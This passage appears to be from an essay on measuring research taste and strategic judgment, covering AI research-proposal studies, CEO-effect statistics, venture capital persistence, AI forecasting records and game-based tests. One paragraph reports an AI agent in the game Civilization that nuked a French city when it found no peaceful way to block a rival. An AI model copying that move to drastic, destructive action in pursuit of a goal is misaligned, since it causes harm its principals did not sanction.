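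The study, with 83 sets of proposals, was too small to rule out a modest skill at ranking. A random pick would match the auditors' favourite 20% of the time, and the margin of error around that 20% would be about nine percentage points even if the sets were independent. The real margin is probably larger, because the sets all came from the same seven papers.

Whether an experiment passed its threshold is also a poor measure of taste, because the models chose the thresholds. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and whether each passed depended on the threshold the model chose. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. The AI reviewers rated all four results as supporting the hypothesis.

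Some differences between models were large enough to see with only seven papers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way more often than two Claude models did. The gap was 48 percentage points and in the same direction for every paper. But the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments. Which models have better taste therefore depends on whether originality or promise matters more. It also depends on the judges, since two of the three were among the models being compared.

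### Is matching other researchers skill or conformity?

Another possible way to measure problem choice is to compare it with what researchers go on to publish. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature on four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. They compared the proposals' citations, problems, motivations, approaches and research plans with those of papers that people published between January and August 2026.

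The researchers set a human standard by measuring how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. The proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on specific approaches and plans.

These percentages don't show how far AI trails people at the same task. Researchers who published in 2026 could react to new results and to one another's work throughout the year, while the agents could search only the literature up to 2025. A fairer comparison would have human researchers write proposals using only the same literature.

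A proposal that resembles a later paper can reflect skill, because researchers tend to publish ideas that worked at least reasonably well. But researchers also follow fashions, funding and available tools, so someone who predicts those well will score well without knowing which problems matter. The same scoring penalizes anyone who finds an important problem that everyone else has missed. Proxy scores, which compare forecasters with a crowd, have the same weakness.

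Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, especially on how likely they were to succeed, and gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper resembled. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker. However, the experts may favor ideas that are fashionable in their field, and a few proposals could be excellent even though the average rating was low.

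An older model also outscored a newer one, which is harder to explain if idea matching measures judgment. In machine learning systems research, when the agents received no topic or map of the field, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 4.3% on idea matching, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored 1.4%. The measure counts how much of the human research at least one proposal covers, so it rewards varied proposals, and Llama's were about twice as varied.

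If a measure of research taste is based on citations or other publication data, models may be able to raise their scores by looking up that data. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores models' judgments of how innovative papers in six fields are against an index calculated from publication records. Models generally did better with tools for looking up such records, but some of that improvement may come from finding information that went into the index rather than from better judgment.

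Studies in other fields also suggest that AI is better at designing research than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. But one political scientist is a narrow standard, and a good question can look unpromising until someone answers it.

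Expert opinion about untested ideas can be biased as well as noisy. Kanke describes research in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried out the ideas. A stronger test of problem choice would be to pay researchers to complete a random selection of proposals, including ones that experts dislike and nobody else is pursuing. This would take years and require enough unrelated projects that one lucky discovery didn't decide the result.

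## Can strategic judgment be measured?

Strategic judgment is skill at making big decisions, such as whether to enter a war, buy a competitor or build a factory. Researchers can measure parts of it, including how well someone forecasts the consequences of a choice. Measuring the whole skill in one person is much harder, because people make few such decisions in a career and the results also depend on rivals, timing and chance.

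It takes about 200 independent decisions to tell 60% accuracy from guesswork, as with pairs of research proposals. A chief executive who makes three such decisions a year would need about 65 years. Someone would also have to know which option was better each time. If a company buys a rival and its profits fall, for example, they might have fallen further without the purchase.

A decision can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose an adviser thinks a neighbouring country has a 60% chance of invading unless the government reinforces the border. The government does so, the risk drops to 10%, and no invasion comes. If the 60% forecast is scored against that outcome, its Brier score is 0.36, much worse than the 0.01 for a colleague who said 10% all along, even though the adviser's warning may have persuaded the government to act.

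Comparing leaders who made different choices doesn't solve the problem, because leaders choose for reasons that also affect the results. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the American economy is likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win. Similarly, a manager who takes over only failing companies may have a worse record than a less able manager who takes over healthy ones.

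Strategic judgment is also hard to measure because rivals react. A price cut may win customers for a month and then start a price war, and a plan that surprised competitors once may fail the next time because they expect it.

### How much do chief executives matter?

Since the 1970s, researchers have estimated the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance they attribute to chief executive officers (CEOs). They usually measure performance by return on assets, a company's profit divided by the value of what it owns. After accounting for the variation that the year, the industry and the company itself can explain, they attribute any remaining difference between one CEO's tenure and the next to the CEOs. Most estimates have been near 15%.

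Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that chance could produce much of the measured CEO effect. Fitza found an effect of 17.7% in data on about 1,400 American companies from 1993 to 2012, then replaced every yearly return with a random number and repeated the analysis 100 times. CEOs can't influence random numbers, but the average CEO effect was still 13.3%. Fitza subtracted the top of the margin of error, 13.8%, from 17.7% and concluded that only 3.9% was clearly distinguishable from chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, describe this test and dispute its conclusion.

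Random numbers produce a CEO effect because the method calculates an average for each CEO, and averages of a few random numbers differ. Quigley and Graffin repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 companies, so the method fit 2,228 more averages than there were companies. In pure noise, the extra averages should explain about 2,228 / 20,348, or 11%, of the variation, and that is what they found.

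But Fitza's subtraction removes too much, because real performance is not pure noise. In Quigley and Graffin's data, year, industry, company and CEO together explained 56% of the variation, so chance could inflate the CEO effect less than it does in random data. A standard correction for the number of averages lowers the effect from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data.

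Another weakness of the older method is that its estimate depends on the order in which researchers account for industry, company and CEO. If they account for the CEO first, the CEO effect rises from 18.0% to 52.8%, because the CEOs' averages then absorb lasting differences between companies. Quigley and Graffin prefer a multilevel model, which estimates how much industries, companies within an industry, and CEOs within a company each vary. With this model, the estimated CEO effect is 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

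This deals with the statistical artefact. But both studies drew new random numbers for each company every year, whereas real luck can last for years. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that a CEO may benefit from a product a predecessor developed, or suffer for a predecessor's mistakes, as Mary Barra did when she inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors.

Luck that persists from year to year could be mistaken for a CEO's effect on performance. Suppose a company has two CEOs for five years each, and neither affects its performance. The company's luck in one year has a correlation of 0.5 with its luck the next year, 0.25 with the year after that, and so on. Years under the same CEO are closer together, so their average correlation is 0.31, compared with 0.08 for years under different CEOs. In a multilevel model that doesn't account for this persistence, the gap would appear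 as a CEO effect of about 23% of the variation. That is as large as Quigley and Graffin's estimate, although real luck may be less persistent.

The CEO effect measures how widely results vary among CEOs. If luck is unrelated to ability, lasting luck widens that spread, because the variance of CEOs' results is the variance of their ability plus the variance of their luck. Luck would narrow the spread only if it tended to favour the worse CEOs. Quigley and Graffin argue that lasting luck should cancel out over many CEOs, because it hides real differences as well as creating false ones. This seems wrong, because luck cancels out of the CEOs' average performance but not out of the spread.

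Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is still mostly luck. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, had introduced a method that gives a much larger effect, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, generally confirmed their result in a much bigger sample. But adding companies can't settle the disagreement about lasting luck, because each additional CEO's results also include it.

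Even a real CEO effect would include much besides strategic judgment, such as the ability to motivate staff. It could also include other people's work. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 CEOs and 11,501 other top managers and found that the other managers' effects were smaller than the CEOs' but still important.

### Does success in venture capital show good judgment?

Investors in private companies make more decisions than CEOs, and the results are easier to compare. A private equity firm raises money for a fund, usually invests it within about five years, and returns the proceeds within ten to twelve. Venture capital funds back start-ups, while buyout funds buy established companies.

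*Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that firms with one successful fund tended to do well with the next, in marked contrast to mutual funds. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) reports that the correlation between the returns of consecutive funds was nearly 0.5 overall and close to 0.7 for venture capital.

Kaplan and Schoar used data that firms and their investors volunteered. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) used investors' own accounting records for 2,337 American funds started between 1984 and 2015. When a firm's previous venture capital fund finished in the top quarter, its next one did so 45% of the time, compared with the 25% that luck would produce. For buyout funds, the figure was 35%.

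Investors can't fully exploit this persistence, because firms usually ask for money for the next fund three to five years into the life of the current one. Harris and colleagues therefore ranked the earlier funds again, using only the results available at that point. Among buyout funds raised after 2000, persistence disappeared. In venture capital it became weaker. These are the average results of the next venture capital fund, where 1.00 means that investors did as well as they would have done in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

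| How the earlier fund was ranked | Next fund, if the earlier one was in the top quarter | Next fund, if the earlier one was in the bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| By its final results | 2.22 | 0.75 |
| By its results when the firm sought new money | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| The same, for funds raised after 2000 | 1.37 | 1.05 |

Another problem is that a firm's consecutive funds overlap by about six years on average. If technology companies boom during those years, both funds do well. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, estimate that this shared luck accounts for 44% of the measured persistence.

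They still found large lasting differences between firms. A venture capital firm that just makes the top quarter in true ability should earn its investors about 6.6 percentage points a year more than one at the edge of the bottom quarter. But individual funds are so noisy that lasting differences between firms accounted for only about 3.5% of the variance in returns. If each new fund brought independent luck, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a firm's record the following reliability:

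| Number of venture capital funds | Reliability of the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.64 |

Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that a venture capital firm with a top-quarter record over five funds has a 37% chance of being in the top quarter for expected future returns. For a buyout firm with the same record, the chance is 47%. They conclude that investors need to see at least 25 funds from a venture capital firm to identify it as one of the best with reasonable certainty, which would take roughly a century at one fund every three to five years.

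Even if investors could wait that long, they would learn which firms earn high returns, but not necessarily which have good judgment. Nanda and colleagues examined 46,013 individual venture capital investments, according to IESE, the business school where Samila works. They counted how many of the companies went public, or sold shares on the stock market for the first time. One additional success among a firm's first ten investments predicted a later success rate about 1.6 percentage points higher. Fewer than one in five investments succeeded, so this is a relative increase of 8%.

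About half of this advantage disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. Firms with early success had largely invested in the right places at the right times, and they showed no consistent ability to pick such places again. Nanda and colleagues think these firms most likely kept succeeding because early success gave them access to better deals. Founders will accept worse terms to get prestigious backers, and other investors invite successful firms to join their deals.

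Two firms with equal judgment could therefore have different success rates for years because one of them got lucky at the start. The usual test for persistence assumes that luck in one period is unrelated to luck in the next, but here early luck improves later opportunities. A longer record would make the difference in success rates clearer but wouldn't show what caused it. The cause may not matter to someone choosing a fund, since a good reputation can earn money too, but it should matter to an employer hiring one of the firm's partners, who may no longer benefit from the firm's reputation after leaving.

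*Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* found that the results of pension funds and other institutions that choose among private equity funds varied more than they would have if the institutions had picked funds at random. This suggests differences in skill, but better access to the most sought-after funds could produce the same pattern. A cleaner test of judgment would offer several investors the same set of deals and record which ones they would accept.

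### When many forecasts depend on one trend

Predictions about AI seem to offer a quicker test of strategic judgment, because many of them resolve within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Here are some of the results:

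| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
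| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The five large errors in the same direction largely share one cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the earlier, slower one. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the two. AI stayed on the faster trend, so anyone who had bet on it did well on nearly every question. If progress had slowed, much of the ranking would probably have reversed.

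Suppose one forecaster gave the faster trend a 60% chance of continuing and another gave it 30%. If the trend continues, the result favours the first forecaster by odds of 2 to 1. Scoring them on 20 benchmarks that all follow the trend adds little further evidence. If the luck on any two benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.7), or about 1.4.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, shows how closely such predictions can be linked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) summarise many separate predictions with a single number, the overall pace of progress. They estimated it at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

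Predicting AI's capabilities is partly separate from predicting how people will use it. Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, but he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

Misses in several years are better evidence than misses on several benchmarks in one year. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. This is fairly good evidence that superforecasters as a group have expected too little from AI, but much weaker evidence about which individual has the best judgment. An AI executive who always expects rapid progress will look perceptive for as long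 as the boom lasts, as will an economist who predicts faster growth every January.

### Breaking a decision into forecasts

An organisation can learn more from each decision by asking for forecasts that resolve sooner. Before building a factory, for example, its managers could forecast the construction cost, the date of the building permit, next year's orders and whether a rival will expand. Twenty such forecasts on each of ten decisions would make 200. If the luck on forecasts about the same decision has a correlation of 0.2, each decision provides as much information as about four independent questions, and the whole set as much as about 42. This is clearly better than ten outcomes, but still only enough to reveal very large errors.

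Accurate answers also don't help if nobody asks the question that matters. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by a developer of AI for governments, describes an AI agent playing the strategy game *Civilization*. By the middle of the game, the agent led in trade, had allies on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory, but it had overlooked France, whose cultural influence had been spreading for about 100 turns. When the agent noticed, it couldn't find a peaceful way to stop France, so it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

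Forecasts about the agent's trade and alliances could all have been correct without revealing this threat. But one game can't show how good the agent's judgment is, since even a strong player sometimes loses because of an oversight.

Breaking a decision into forecasts also leaves the rejected option untested. Managers can forecast sales with and without a new factory, but only one of those forecasts can be scored. Forecasters may be worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this for AI systems around late 2025. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions.

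### Seeing what the alternative would have brought

A randomised trial gives a policy to some people or places and withholds it from others at random, so researchers can observe both alternatives. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026 and offers $500,000 in prizes for its pilot, asks teams to predict the results of such trials with computer models. Entrants see each trial's plan but not its results. This tests causal judgment, which ordinary forecasting questions usually don't. It works best for policies that can be tried on many people at once, so it reveals less about decisions such as whether to go to war.

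Games can also include rivals. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, to test forecasts of a decision's effects. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times with each choice. The difference in average results shows the decision's effect, even if either choice could lead to a win or a loss in a single game.

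The same approach could make it practical to rank AI strategists. If one agent has a 60% chance of beating another, it takes about 200 independent games to show that it is better. Computers can run that many games, whereas a company can't replay its past acquisitions. The games should start from varied positions, or the result may show only that the agent is good at one map.

A harder problem to fix is that a game's rules stay the same and its players know what counts as winning, while a government may not know what a rival wants or even what its own goal should be. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in games and in real life, which would make games useful for studying that gap. Nobody has yet shown that skill at playing the games carries over to running a country.

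### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

Decision-makers can also write down their options, reasons and probabilities in advance. If a manager gives a product launch a 70% chance of success and it fails, the record shows that the manager considered failure a serious possibility. It also stops the manager from later misremembering the estimate as 40%.

Written reasons can show which part of a judgment was wrong. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of AI progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building better agents. All four have kept working so far, although about half of Todd's figures for how capable AI would be by the end of 2026 were too low. A simple score would count those figures as errors without showing that the reasoning was largely sound.

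Reviewers can judge the reasoning behind a decision, ideally before anyone knows the result, so that a lucky success doesn't make a careless decision look wise. They can check whether the decision-maker considered serious alternatives, looked at similar past cases and asked how rivals would respond. But they may reward people who write well or share the reviewers' assumptions, and they can learn little from a written plan about how someone will react when it goes wrong.

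An organisation can test whether such reviews predict success by pooling decisions from many people. No manager makes 200 major decisions, but 50 managers might make 200 between them. If reviewers rate the reasoning without knowing the results, the organisation can check whether the better-rated decisions turned out better. Luck and differences in difficulty would still affect the results, so 200 decisions might not be enough to detect a weak relationship. The pooled decisions could show that the reviews predict success in general, even though each manager's four decisions would be far too few to judge that manager by results alone.
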